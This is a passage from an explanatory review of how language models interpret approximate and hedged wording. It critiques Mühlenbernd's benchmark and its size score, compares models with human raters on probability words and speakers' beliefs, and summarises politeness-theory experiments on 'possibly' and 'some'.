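The models were GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They rated the speaker in all four versions of each dialogue on the same six traits that people rated, for a total of 144 questions. Each model answered every question ten times under each of four prompts, giving 5,760 answers.

The minimal prompt reads like instructions to a human participant. It gives the dialogue, asks how competent (for example) Jamie sounds, and tells the model to reply with only a single number. The sample prompt printed for "competent" asks how "confident" Jamie sounds, though confidence is not one of the six traits. This is probably a slip in the appendix, but if the models were given that question, their ratings of competence would not be comparable with people's.

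The alternatives prompt adds a worked example before the dialogue, in which Sam is asked when a meeting starts and says "at around 9". The example explains that an approximate answer can be polite because it leaves out unnecessary detail, and rates Sam's politeness at 6.

The knowledge-and-motives prompt changes the question instead. It tells the model that speakers who know different amounts and want different things can use the same words, and not to settle on one explanation unless the context supports it. It then asks for two or three possible reasons for the speaker's wording and a "balanced" evaluation. The fourth prompt combines the worked example with these instructions.

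The added worked example is based on the RSA model's emphasis on alternatives, and the added instructions are based on the Social Evaluation Model. *Do Large Language Models Approximate Social Meaning?* proposed testing whether language models judge speakers more as people do when a prompt leads them through the Social Evaluation Model's steps.

### Measuring direction and size

Mühlenbernd's benchmark consists of the ten effects that were statistically significant in people. Five are effects of wording, and five are interactions between wording and situation.

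The first measure is agreement in direction, the share of these effects that go the same way in the model as in people. The second is the Effect Size Ratio, the model's difference divided by the human difference, so a ratio of 2 means the model's effect is twice as large as people's. The third is the Calibration Deviation Score (the "size score" from here on), the average distance of these ratios from 1. Lower is better, and 0 means every effect is the same size in the model as in people.

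In the following example, with invented numbers, the "gap" is how much more competent the exact speaker seems than the approximate one.

| | People | Model | Ratio | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with the insurance agent | 0.8 | 1.6 | | |
| Gap with the friend | 0.2 | 0.9 | | |
| Effect of wording (average gap) | 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Interaction (difference between the gaps) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.17 | 0.17 |

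This model correctly rates the exact speaker as more competent and correctly predicts that exactness matters more to the agent. It also estimates the effect of the situation well, but it overestimates the general advantage of being exact. Its size score over these two effects is 0.83.

### Every direction right, most sizes wrong

All three models got the direction of all ten effects right under all four prompts.

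They differed much more in size. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.39, Claude 0.54 and Gemini 1.48. Gemini exaggerated both kinds of effect, sometimes by a factor of two or three. Claude exaggerated the effects of wording, while GPT-4o-mini's were about the right size or too small.

Mühlenbernd also compared the ratings themselves. Claude did best under the combined prompt, where the rank correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.95. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the ratings. The concordance correlation, which reaches 1 only if the two sets of ratings are identical, was 0.80. It was lower than the rank correlation for every model and prompt.

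The difference would matter to anyone using such a model to assess people. Suppose an employer scored interview transcripts automatically, and a candidate said they had "about five years" of experience. If Gemini's exaggeration carried over, the candidate would lose two or three times as many points as they would with a typical human rater. Mühlenbernd warns against using automated social judgments in important decisions without careful human oversight.

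### What ten right directions are worth

A model would be very unlikely to get all ten directions right by chance, but it could do so without much understanding. In all ten effects, the exact speaker gets either a higher rating or a bigger advantage when precision matters. A model that followed the rule "exact is better, and more so when exactness matters" would get nine right without considering what Jamie knows or wants. To get the tenth, that exact speakers seem more pedantic, it would also need to associate exactness with fussiness.

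People may use the same rule. The models' perfect score shows that their judgments reflect what people value in an answer and in which situations, but it doesn't show how the models reach those judgments.

The benchmark also leaves out the two effects that people did not show, the overall effect of wording on likeability and the interaction for pedantry. A model that rated exact speakers much more likeable in every situation would not score lower for it. The ratio of the model's effect to the human one is hard to measure when the human difference is close to zero, but a benchmark could at least count how often a model's ratings differ clearly where people's don't.

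### What the size score rewards

The size score ignores the direction of an effect. If people rated the exact speaker 0.5 points higher and a model rated that speaker 0.5 points lower, the ratio would be 1 and the model would get a perfect score for that effect. This doesn't affect these results, because the models got every direction right, but anyone who reuses the score should report direction too.

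More seriously, the score can penalise exaggerating an effect more than missing it entirely. An effect can't be smaller than zero, so the penalty for understating one can never exceed 1, while the penalty for exaggerating has no limit. A model that gave every speaker a 4 would show no effects and score exactly 1.00, which is better than Gemini's 1.48, even though Gemini recognised every difference that people saw.

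A model that halves an effect gets a penalty of 0.5, while one that doubles it gets a penalty of 1. This helps GPT-4o-mini, the only model that tends to understate effects. A model whose effects were all 61% as large as people's would score 0.39, as GPT-4o-mini did. If it exaggerated by the same factor, making its effects 1.64 times as large as people's, it would score 0.64, worse than Claude's 0.54. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios would treat the two errors alike.

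Ratios are also unstable when the human effect is small. A model that exceeds the human difference by 0.6 points gets a penalty of 3 if that difference is 0.2 points, but only 0.6 if it is 1.0. One or two small human effects could therefore account for much of a model's score.

The table shows a simpler measure that avoids these problems, the root-mean-square error. It is how far each model's ratings typically were from people's average ratings, in points on the seven-point scale.

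| | Minimal | Alternatives | Knowledge and motives | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 1.42 | 1.07 | 1.13 |

By this measure, Claude was slightly closer to people than GPT-4o-mini with the minimal prompt, but GPT-4o-mini was closer on the size score. Gemini was the furthest from people on both.

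Mühlenbernd repeated this comparison with individual people's ratings instead of their averages. The errors were 0.5 to 0.9 points larger, which Mühlenbernd takes as a sign that using averages did not create the mismatch. But the increase only reflects how much people disagree with each other. The difference between the two squared errors is about 1.72 for every model and prompt. This is the variance of people's ratings within a condition, so individuals typically differed from their condition's average by about 1.3 points.

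That figure helps show whether the models' errors are larger than chance would produce. About 15 people rated each version of each dialogue, so a group's average would typically be off by about a third of a point. Even the smallest error in the table, 0.55, is larger.

### Did the prompts make the models consider the speaker?

The size scores for the two models that exaggerated changed a good deal with the prompt.

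| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0.54 | 1.48 |
| Alternatives | 0.72 | 2.09 |
| Knowledge and motives | 0.31 | 0.85 |
| Combined | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Asking about knowledge and motives cut both scores by a little over 40%, and the worked example raised them. GPT-4o-mini was less sensitive and did best with the combined prompt, at 0.30.

Mühlenbernd suggests that models judge speakers more moderately when they consider how uncertain the speaker's knowledge and motives are, and that they exaggerate the contrast between "$500" and "about $500" if they are prompted to compare these alternatives without considering that uncertainty. This interpretation fits the Social Evaluation Model.

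The prompts change more than the reasoning, however. The knowledge-and-motives prompt also asks for a "balanced" evaluation and tells the model not to jump to conclusions. A model could comply by moving all its ratings towards the middle of the scale, without thinking about Jamie. Gemini exaggerated nearly everything, and its effects averaged roughly 2.5 times the size of people's with the minimal prompt and 1.85 times with this one. Moving every rating a quarter of the way towards 4 would produce the same improvement. A control prompt that asked for a balanced evaluation without mentioning knowledge or motives would show how much of the improvement comes from that request.

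The same prompt also contains contradictory instructions. The model must list two or three reasons and then, as in the minimal prompt, answer with a single number and no other text. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have listed the reasons in the hidden reasoning it writes before replying. GPT-4o-mini writes no hidden reasoning, so it could only give the number, and any effect the prompt had on its ratings did not come from writing out reasons.

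The worked example may have drawn models' ratings towards the upper end of the scale, because it rates Sam at 6 and models often copy features of an example. If it raised all the ratings equally, the differences between speakers and the size score would stay the same. GPT-4o-mini's results somewhat fit this pattern. With the worked example, its typical error fell from 0.81 to 0.57 points, while its size score for the effects of wording barely changed, from 0.33 to 0.30.

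Anchoring of this kind can't explain why Claude and Gemini exaggerated more. Perhaps the example drew their attention to precision, since its reasoning starts with the observation that Sam "gives an approximate answer rather than an exact time", which is the feature the experiment varies. The example's main point, that approximate answers can be perfectly polite, should have narrowed the gap between the speakers if the models had applied it.

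Small changes in presentation can also change a model's ratings as much as instructions about how to think. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) tested many combinations of model, prompt and answer format on a clinical questionnaire. Reversing which letter stood for which answer changed the results two to four times as much as telling the model to act as a psychiatrist. The choice of combination contributed 10.6 times as much to the variation in accuracy as the choice of patients in the first dataset, and 5.6 times as much in the second. Mühlenbernd tried only one wording of each prompt, so some of the differences between the four prompts may come from details unrelated to the theory.

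Mühlenbernd suggests that human listeners, too, may need to consider the alternatives and the speaker's knowledge together, because the combined prompt was the only one that improved on the minimal prompt for every model on all four measures that are sensitive to size. Results from three models are weak evidence for this. For Gemini, the combined prompt was much worse than the knowledge-and-motives prompt alone (1.34 against 0.85), and for Claude it was slightly worse on the interactions. More importantly, a prompt may help a model imitate people's average ratings without reflecting how people arrive at them. As a better test, Mühlenbernd proposes varying whether human participants can see the alternative wordings and whether they know anything about the speaker's situation.

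### Simulated participants exaggerate elsewhere too

Researchers in other fields who have tried using language models in place of survey participants often find the same pattern of effects that go in the right direction but are too large.

The largest such test is in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues. They collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans and had GPT-4 simulate how such samples would respond to each condition. They then estimated each effect by subtracting one condition's simulated average from another's. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

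The published version, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It confirms the strong correlation between predicted and actual effects, including for studies that were unpublished at GPT-4's training data cutoff, so GPT-4 wasn't just remembering the results. But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation can't detect this, because a model that always predicted twice the true effect would still correlate perfectly with the truth.

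In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 experiments from psychology and management with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects and 46% to 63% of the interactions, and their effects were about two to three times as large as people's. When the original study found no effect, the models still produced a significant one 68% to 83% of the time.

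That last figure is relevant to the two effects missing from Mühlenbernd's benchmark. If models often find differences where people see none, a test that includes only differences people do see will overstate how closely the models match people.

The effect sizes in the two studies are not quite comparable, though. Cui and colleagues used a standardised measure, which gives the difference between two groups relative to the variation within them. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will score high on it even if its average answers match people's exactly. Mühlenbernd compared differences in points on the scale, so uniform answers cannot by themselves inflate the ratios. Gemini's exaggeration is therefore harder to dismiss as a statistical artefact.

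Not all models exaggerate the effects seen in people. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) had models rate the accuracy of political headlines, with or without feedback from an AI on how credible each headline was. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects and how they varied between groups, while others exaggerated or distorted their sizes. GPT-4o-mini is another exception because it tends to understate the effects of wording.

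### Why a model might exaggerate

Models may show larger differences than the human average for a reason that has little to do with pragmatics. The human average combines people who noticed the word "about" and minded it with people who didn't notice or didn't care. If half the participants rate Jamie one point lower for saying "about $500" to the insurance agent, and the other half make no distinction, the average difference is half a point. A model that always responds like the first half will show a difference of one point, so its ratio to the human average is 2, even though many individual people respond exactly as it does. Averaging ten runs of the model wouldn't change the ratio, because every run would show the same one-point difference.

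A model might also simply use more of the scale than people do, giving 2s and 7s where people give 4s and 5s.

Either explanation would stretch all the effects by about the same factor. This fits Gemini, whose size scores with the minimal prompt were 1.57 for the interactions and about 1.39 for the effects of wording, if the overall score weights the ten effects equally. It doesn't fit Claude, which scored 0.23 for the interactions and 0.54 overall, implying about 0.85 for the effects of wording on the same assumption. Claude was nearly right about how much more precision matters to an insurance agent than to a friend, but gave exact speakers far too much credit in general. Unless the ends of the scale limited its ratings, this looks more like a mistake about the speaker than a stretched scale. For example, Claude might underestimate how often well-informed people say "about" in casual conversation.

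The human data can't show how many participants cared about the wording, because each rated only one version of one dialogue. Researchers could have the same people rate both versions some weeks apart, so that the comparison wasn't obvious. If some people consistently marked Jamie down by a point and others not at all, a model that marked Jamie down by a point would look less strange.

The distinction also matters for correcting a model. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), adjusting prompts until a model's answers look more human offers no statistical guarantee, but researchers can validly calibrate the model's estimates if they also collect some human answers. If a model exaggerated every effect by a factor of 2.5, researchers could estimate that factor from a small human sample and divide by it. Claude would need one correction for wording and another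 for the situation, and perhaps more for dialogues about other subjects.

Improving the ratings overall won't necessarily fix the differences between them either. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that simulated data can look realistic and still give the wrong effects. GPT-4o-mini is a small case of this, since the worked example moved its ratings much closer to people's but hardly changed the effects of wording.

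### Newer models and new dialogues

All three models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. Newer models might well do better, as they did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. But Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people's ratings less well than the less advanced GPT-4o-mini, so greater general ability doesn't guarantee a closer match.

The test would be easy to repeat because the human ratings and the models' answers are public. Reusing the same six dialogues would be risky, though, since newer models may have seen them and the results in training. With only six, a single unusual dialogue can also noticeably change the average, and people may react differently to an approximate price than to an approximate time or distance. A repetition would be more informative with several dozen new dialogues and fresh human ratings for each.

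## Hedged answers as signs of how sure the speaker is

When a speaker says "about fifty", the listener has to work out whether the speaker knows the exact figure. "It's probably fifty" expresses some doubt, but the listener still has to judge how much, and whether it is genuine, since people also hedge to be polite. The listener must also separate what the speaker believes from what the listener knows, which has been difficult for language models.

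### Vaguer content or weaker commitment

In "His feet were sort of blue," the hedge makes the description vaguer by letting in colors that are nearly blue, though the speaker may have no doubt about what they see. In "I think his feet were blue," the hedge weakens the speaker's commitment to the description without changing the description itself. Ellen Prince and colleagues drew this distinction in 1982, in a study of how physicians talk to one another, and called hedges like "I think" and "probably" shields.

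Approximators such as "about" loosen what a sentence says, as "sort of" does, but they apply to numbers. The question "Are you sure?" distinguishes both from shields such as "probably". Somebody who has said "about fifty" or "sort of blue" can reply "Completely" without contradiction, but somebody who has said "probably fifty" can't unless they take the hedge back. "Probably fifty" states that the speaker is unsure, while "about fifty" only suggests that they don't know the exact number.

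### What number is "likely"?

Researchers measure how sure a hedge makes a speaker sound by asking people to turn it into a percentage. For most words, the averages are similar across collections of studies. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review of 145 terms from 24 studies, gives averages of 84% for "very likely" and 10% for "rare". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined older studies into a table of 115 expressions, with an average of 336 ratings each. Their figure for "very likely" is 85%.

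Individuals differ much more than these averages suggest. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, most reviews find that each person is consistent in how they interpret such words, but one may take "likely" to mean a chance of at least 50% and another at least 75%. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 94 people what probability each of fourteen expressions conveyed, in steps of five percentage points. Always giving the most popular answer would have matched a randomly chosen participant only 28% of the time, and participants' own answers matched one another about 18% of the time.

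People vary most in how they interpret "possible." Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz pooled twenty studies and found an average of about 37%, but one group of people answered near zero and another near 50%. Duan and colleagues' table gives 46%. Perhaps some people keep to the literal meaning, which excludes only the impossible, while others reason that nobody would bother to mention a remote chance.

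Official definitions don't always match these averages. On the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, described in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "very likely" means 90% to 100%. A typical reader takes the phrase to mean about 85% and will therefore think the panel less sure than it is. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) compared 924 people's interpretations of such words with the numerical ranges that US intelligence agencies use. People kept to the ranges less closely for negative words such as "unlikely".

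How sure a hedged answer sounds also depends on the language. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) had native speakers of seven languages read GPT-5 mini's hedged answers to factual questions. For each answer, the speakers gave a lower and an upper limit for how likely the AI seemed to think it was right. These ranges were 22 to 29 percentage points wide on average, so even a single reader takes a hedge to mean a range of probabilities. The middle of the range averaged about 58% in Italian, 50% in English and 47% in Japanese. Italian and Hindi speakers gave especially high numbers to the weakest hedges, and Japanese speakers gave low numbers to the strongest.

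Some of these differences may come from the hedges, because GPT-5 mini wrote separate answers in each language and may simply have chosen stronger wording in Italian. Each language also had only seven to ten readers after the researchers dropped those who failed attention checks. The study does make it risky to apply an English table of probability words to other languages. (Terranova and colleagues also found that models' own hedges don't reliably match their internal confidence.)

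### How models convert the same words

Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues asked people and GPT-4 to turn 23 probabilistic phrases into percentages, as if a doctor or a financial adviser had used them (*A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, 2024). GPT-4's percentages differed less from the human participants' than the median participant's did. But they were more spread out. Where GPT-4 put two phrases ten points apart, the median person put them about eight apart.

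Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on eleven words and compared the results with Mosteller and Youtz's averages for people. Taken together, the models ranked the words in the same order as people and gave almost the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most of the other words higher numbers than people do. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, or roughly five extra points per word. For "very likely" and "very unlikely", the difference is only one or two points per word.

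A model that reads a doctor's note calling side effects "unlikely" may therefore interpret the doctor as slightly more worried than a human reader would. But individual people disagree with each other by much more than five points.

The models and people differed most on "possible", which the models put at about 51% on average and people at 37%. Duan and colleagues' figure for people was 46%, which would remove most of that gap, so the gap may be due more to the choice of human studies than to the models. Some recent models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave nearly the same number for "possible" every time, but their answers varied when the researchers asked for an explanation. They may have been switching between the two ways people read the word, but ten answers per word are too few to tell.

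Small models were much less consistent than large ones in a test by Petridis and colleagues. The researchers gave each model a number, asked for a word to describe it, and then asked separately what number that word stood for. GPT-5.5's answers differed from the original number by 4.5 points on average. Llama 3 8B's differed by 27.7 points, a larger error than if it had answered 50 every time.

These tests cover vocabulary. Petridis and colleagues asked for the probability of "the event described by the word", without specifying a speaker or an event. A model can know that "likely" means about 70% and still misjudge how sure a particular speaker is, because the model may have its own views about the claim being hedged.

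### The speaker's belief and the facts

Suppose Sonia says she thinks it's unlikely that Lima is the capital of Peru. Lima is the capital, so she is wrong, but if somebody asks how probable Sonia thinks it is, the answer is still low, perhaps 20%. Her statement is the only evidence of what she believes, so a listener who raises the number because the claim is true is no longer estimating her belief.

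Belem and colleagues tested whether people and models make this mistake. Every item had the form "Maria believes it is likely that...", and participants estimated how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The researchers first used sixty statements that no outsider could check, such as a claim that the speaker's boss has two pets. People's answers to these served as the reference because their own knowledge could hardly interfere. The researchers then made a true and a false statement from each of thirty easy trivia questions. Ten models received nearly the same questions as the people.

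The table shows how far the answers lay, on average, from the reference, in percentage points.

| | Statements nobody could check | Trivia statements |
|---|---|---|
| Individual people | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Gemini | 4.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| ChatGPT | 6.8 | 8.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.6 | 13.7 |

On the statements nobody could check, seven of the ten models matched people's most common answers better than individual people did, partly because models tend to give a typical answer every time. On the trivia statements, all ten models matched people significantly less well, while people agreed with each other almost as much as before.

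GPT-4 seems to be an exception in the table, but the mistake may not show up in this measure, which averages a model's answers for each expression over true and false statements before comparing them with people's. A model that rated speakers ten points too sure of true claims and ten points too unsure of false ones would get a perfect score.

A direct comparison of true and false statements avoids this problem. Across the six best models, the average answer was 7.0 points lower when the statement was false, even though the speakers used the same hedges. The gap was much smaller for people. For "possible", the models' gap was 49.5 points. If that figure is an average over the same six models, this one word accounts for about half of the overall gap, and the other thirteen expressions average less than four points.

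A listener judging how sure a speaker is should give some weight to whether the claim is true, because facts are some evidence of what people believe. For example, most people who have an opinion about the capital of Peru have heard that it is Lima. In the RSA model, a listener combines the speaker's words with prior expectations, which count for more when the words are vague. To illustrate how much this could matter with invented numbers, suppose that speakers are 10%, 50% or 90% sure of a claim. When the claim is true, 10% of speakers are 10% sure, 30% are 50% sure and 60% are 90% sure. When it is false, these shares are reversed.

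| | "Possible" | "Very likely" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of speakers who say it when 10% sure | 40% | 0% |
| Share who say it when 50% sure | 60% | 5% |
| Share who say it when 90% sure | 5% | 60% |
| Listener's estimate of the speaker's certainty, true claim | 48% | 88% |
| Listener's estimate, false claim | 28% | 82% |

A sensible listener could thus show a gap of 20 points for "possible" and 6 for "very likely", so it is unsurprising that the models' knowledge leaked most for "possible". But a gap of nearly fifty points is far larger than these fairly generous assumptions produce. People given the same vague word showed a much smaller gap, and the size of that gap, rather than zero, is the fairest standard for the models.

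The effect held in two checks. With 400 more statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models still rated speakers as surer of true claims than of false ones, by 6 to 17 points. When the researchers averaged each model's possible answers, weighted by probability, instead of taking the most probable one, the gap was 11 to 12 points for GPT-4 and GPT-4o and 28 for ChatGPT.

A model's own beliefs about a claim can also affect how it conveys other people's confidence in that claim. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure, in which scientists thought a claim "probable". It wrote a confident headline when the claim was that humans are the main cause of climate change, and a tentative one when it was that early vaccination increases the risk of autism. This is weaker evidence than the ratings, since a responsible editor who knew exactly how sure the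 scientists were might also tone down a false medical claim.

### Later tests

All ten models are from 2024 or earlier, so these results are dated, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on current models. The closest later work addresses the simpler question of whether a model accepts that somebody holds a belief at all.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE, a benchmark in which a user says "I believe that" followed by a claim, then asks, "Do I believe that?" about the same claim. The answer is always yes, but models often said no when the claim was false. They were right 54% of the time about the user's beliefs and 81% of the time about a third person's. Suzgun's team later extended the work to 24 models, and Stanford (2025) reported that even the most powerful often failed to recognize a false belief.

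Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open models the same task with eighteen ways of expressing the belief. With "I believe", the models were right 28 percentage points more often when the claim was true. With "I am certain", the gap was 49 points, and with "I vaguely remember", it was 50. With "I seriously doubt", the models were right 14 points more often when the claim was false. In each case, the models more readily accepted that the user held an attitude if the facts supported it.

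The result for "I vaguely remember" is partly defensible. In ordinary English, people can't remember something that never happened, so "no" is a reasonable answer if the claim is false. This reasoning doesn't apply to "I am certain", since people are often certain of things that are false.

Nguyen and Salim think the models confuse checking the claim with reporting the belief. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the passages mainly checked the facts. When the claim was false, those passages led to the right answer 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48% to 81% for the four plainest expressions of belief, such as "I think". So the models can usually report a belief correctly, but they often don't unless told not to check facts.

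This could plausibly explain Belem and colleagues' result, but the tests differ in important ways. Nguyen and Salim asked about the user's own belief, which KaBLE suggests is harder for models than a third person's. Belem and colleagues told the models to answer from the speaker's point of view, but the leak persisted. They didn't explicitly forbid the models to consider whether the statement was true, so a repetition should try that and include the strongest commercial models, which Nguyen and Salim left out.

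In the multilingual study, Terranova and colleagues had GPT-5 mini hedge only correct answers, so their data can't show whether readers would have found the same hedge less confident on a wrong answer.

### From unsure to less able

Listeners may also think less of a speaker who hedges. Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, wrote answers to 100 job interview questions in a confident version and a hedged one, with phrases such as "I think" and "it seems" but the same content. Seven models scored them on a five-point rubric. Confident answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, and every model preferred the confident version. Kharchenko and colleagues describe the hedged scores as 25.6% lower, but these averages make them about 20% lower. (The confident scores are about 25% higher than the hedged ones.)

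The models were also less likely to recommend candidates who hedged. When explaining their decisions, they cited a lack of detail in 60 of 66 interviews with hedged answers and 53 of 66 with confident ones, although both versions contained the same information.

No human interviewers scored the same answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models went wrong by human standards. Real interviewers often hold hedging against candidates too. The experiment also doesn't show why the models marked hedging down. They may have inferred that the candidate was unsure and therefore less able, or they may have associated confident prose with good answers. Kharchenko and colleagues cite research suggesting that "I think" is often a habit of speech, more common among women, rather than a sign of real doubt. A listener who knew that a candidate hedged out of habit should treat the hedge as weaker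 evidence of doubt.

Hedging does not always reduce a speaker's credibility. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models express doubt, cites evidence that confident speakers persuade people at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. To judge a speaker's competence well, a listener therefore needs to know whether the claim was true, but should mostly ignore this when judging how certain the speaker is. For example, someone who is "almost certain" of something false has shown poor judgment but is still almost certain.

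No published study seems to ask models to rate both how sure and how competent the same hedging speaker is. It would be informative to do this with true and false claims. Whether the claim is true should barely affect a good listener's rating of how sure the speaker is, but it should clearly affect the rating of competence. A model that confuses the two questions would change both ratings together.

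## Hedged answers as politeness

People usually take "possibly" as a sign that the speaker has doubts. But a speaker who is quite sure of bad news may also say "possibly" to soften it. A listener who suspects this should conclude that the speaker is surer than the words suggest.

### Face

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the word "face" for the good public image that people project and want others to respect. Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson built their theory of politeness on this idea. They pointed out that many ordinary acts threaten somebody's face. Criticism, disagreement and orders threaten the listener's, while an apology threatens the speaker's. Speakers who have to do one of these things usually soften it.

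Brown and Levinson divided the ways of softening a remark into two kinds. Positive politeness builds rapport, for instance by complimenting the listener or showing interest in them. Negative politeness, which includes hedges and indirect phrasing, avoids imposing on the listener. A colleague who calls your decision "possibly unfair" may be sure it was unfair and add "possibly" to avoid accusing you outright.

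Speakers often hedge to be polite. Youmans analysed recorded conversations among American English speakers and judged that 39% of the probability words in them served to protect somebody's face rather than to convey how likely something was.

The inference from "some" to "not all" assumes first that a speaker who believed the "all" sentence would have said it, and then that the speaker knows whether it is true. Ignorance undermines the second assumption, while tact undermines the first. Someone can know that everyone disliked the soup and still tell the cook that "some people" did.

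### A doctor's "possibly"

People interpret the same probability word as a higher probability when it refers to a more serious illness. Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, proposed that politeness explains this. News of a more serious illness threatens the patient's face more, so the patient is more likely to take the doctor's hedge as tact.

Participants in France imagined their family doctor saying, "You will possibly suffer from insomnia soon", and then the same sentence about deafness. The two conditions were about equally common in France. For each illness, participants saw the percentages from 10% to 100% in steps of ten and rated how well each one matched what the doctor thought. At the end, they chose whether the doctor had used this wording because of uncertainty or to break the news tactfully.

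The analysis covered 810 people. The percentages below are averages of the figure that each participant thought matched best.

| | Insomnia | Deafness |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who thought the doctor was being tactful | 17% | 60% |
| Best match, among those who thought the doctor was unsure | 57% | 55% |
| Best match, among those who thought the doctor was being tactful | 71% | 74% |
| Best match, all participants | 59% | 67% |

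The illness hardly matters once we know how a participant explained the doctor's wording. The overall gap of eight points arises almost entirely because more people suspected tact in the case of deafness. If only 17% had suspected it for deafness, as they did for the other illness, the average for deafness would have been about 58%. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both illnesses, the averages for the two were 57% and 56%.

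Those who suspected tact averaged in the low seventies, so they still took the doctor's "possibly" to express some doubt, though less.

The design's weak point is that participants explained the doctor's wording after rating the percentages. Elke Weber and Denis Hilton had earlier proposed that severe outcomes worry people and draw their attention to high probabilities. A participant who gave deafness a high number out of worry might then have picked "tactful" because it fitted the number. An experimenter could rule this out by telling some participants beforehand that this doctor never softens bad news. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also left out 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness. Their theory predicts the reverse pattern for these people, so their answers would have been a good extra test.

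None of this shows that doctors say "possibly" out of tact. *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory* notes that almost all research on politeness and uncertainty concerns the hearer. If a doctor says "possibly" because the outcome is uncertain, but the patient takes it as a polite way of saying "probably", the patient will overestimate the risk and may refuse a useful treatment.

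### "Some people hated your poem"

Bonnefon, Feeney and Villejoubert (2009), in *When some is actually all*, tested the same idea with "some". In their first experiment, 53 students imagined that the five other members of their poetry club had discussed their poem in private, and that one member then told them "some people loved your poem" or "some people hated your poem". Each student read one story with praise and one with criticism, one about a poem and the other about a recipe. Asked whether it was possible that everyone had loved or hated the poem or recipe, 17% said yes for "loved" and 42% for "hated". Fourteen students inferred "not all" only from the praise, and one only from the criticism.

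Another possible explanation is that "some" can be all the listener needs to know. Suppose a company wants to build near a lake where the law protects endangered species, and an expert reports that some of the birds there are endangered. Listeners wouldn't infer that the other birds are safe, because the law applies if any of them are endangered. "Some people hated your poem" may likewise be all a poet needs to hear.

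To check this, Bonnefon and colleagues had 120 students read stories in which the news was equally decisive but hurt different people. In one version, you cooked a chili and are wondering whether to make it again. In the other, you ate at a restaurant and are wondering whether to recommend it. In both, six other people ate the chili. Participants rated, from 1 to 10, how likely the speaker would be to say "some people hated it" or "some people loved it" if she knew that all six did.

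| | All six loved it | All six hated it |
|---|---|---|
| Something you did | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Something a stranger did | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Participants expected the speaker to understate criticism more than praise when the feedback was about them. When it was about a stranger, the difference was small and not significant. The interaction was borderline (p = 0.05), so the evidence against the more mundane explanation is decent but not conclusive. The wording of the question resolved a doubt left by the first experiment about whether participants thought the speaker knew what everybody felt.

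In a third experiment, 50 students rated speakers who do this. Denise knows that all six members of an audience hated your speech, and she tells you that some did. Participants gave her 7.3 out of 10 for kindness, compared with 5.7 when only three of the six had hated it. For accuracy and honesty, speakers who said "some" averaged 3.0 when they knew it was all and 7.1 when it was half. With "loved" instead of "hated", speakers were rated less kind when everyone had loved the speech (3.7) than when half had (6.7), presumably because there is no kind reason to hold back praise.

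### Understanding "not all" without believing it

Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that people are less likely to infer "not all" when the news threatens their face. Mazzarella (2015), in *Politeness, Relevance and Scalar Inferences*, disputed this on theoretical grounds, and Mazzarella, Trouche and colleagues (2018), in *Believing What You're Told*, followed up with experiments. They distinguish working out what a speaker is conveying from deciding whether to believe it. You might understand that Denise wants you to think not everybody hated your speech, but not believe her. If somebody then asks whether it is possible that everybody hated it, you will say yes, just as you would if you had never inferred "not all".

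The first of their two studies had 292 participants after exclusions, and each read either the "loved" or the "hated" version of the speech story. In the second, with 294 participants, the story added that Denise had spoken to everyone in the audience, and the listener asked how the audience had reacted instead of mentioning plans to give the speech again. The table gives the share of participants who thought it possible that everybody had loved or hated the poem, recipe or speech. It includes a 2011 experiment from *Processing scalar inferences in face-threatening contexts*, by Bonnefon, Wim De Neys and Feeney.

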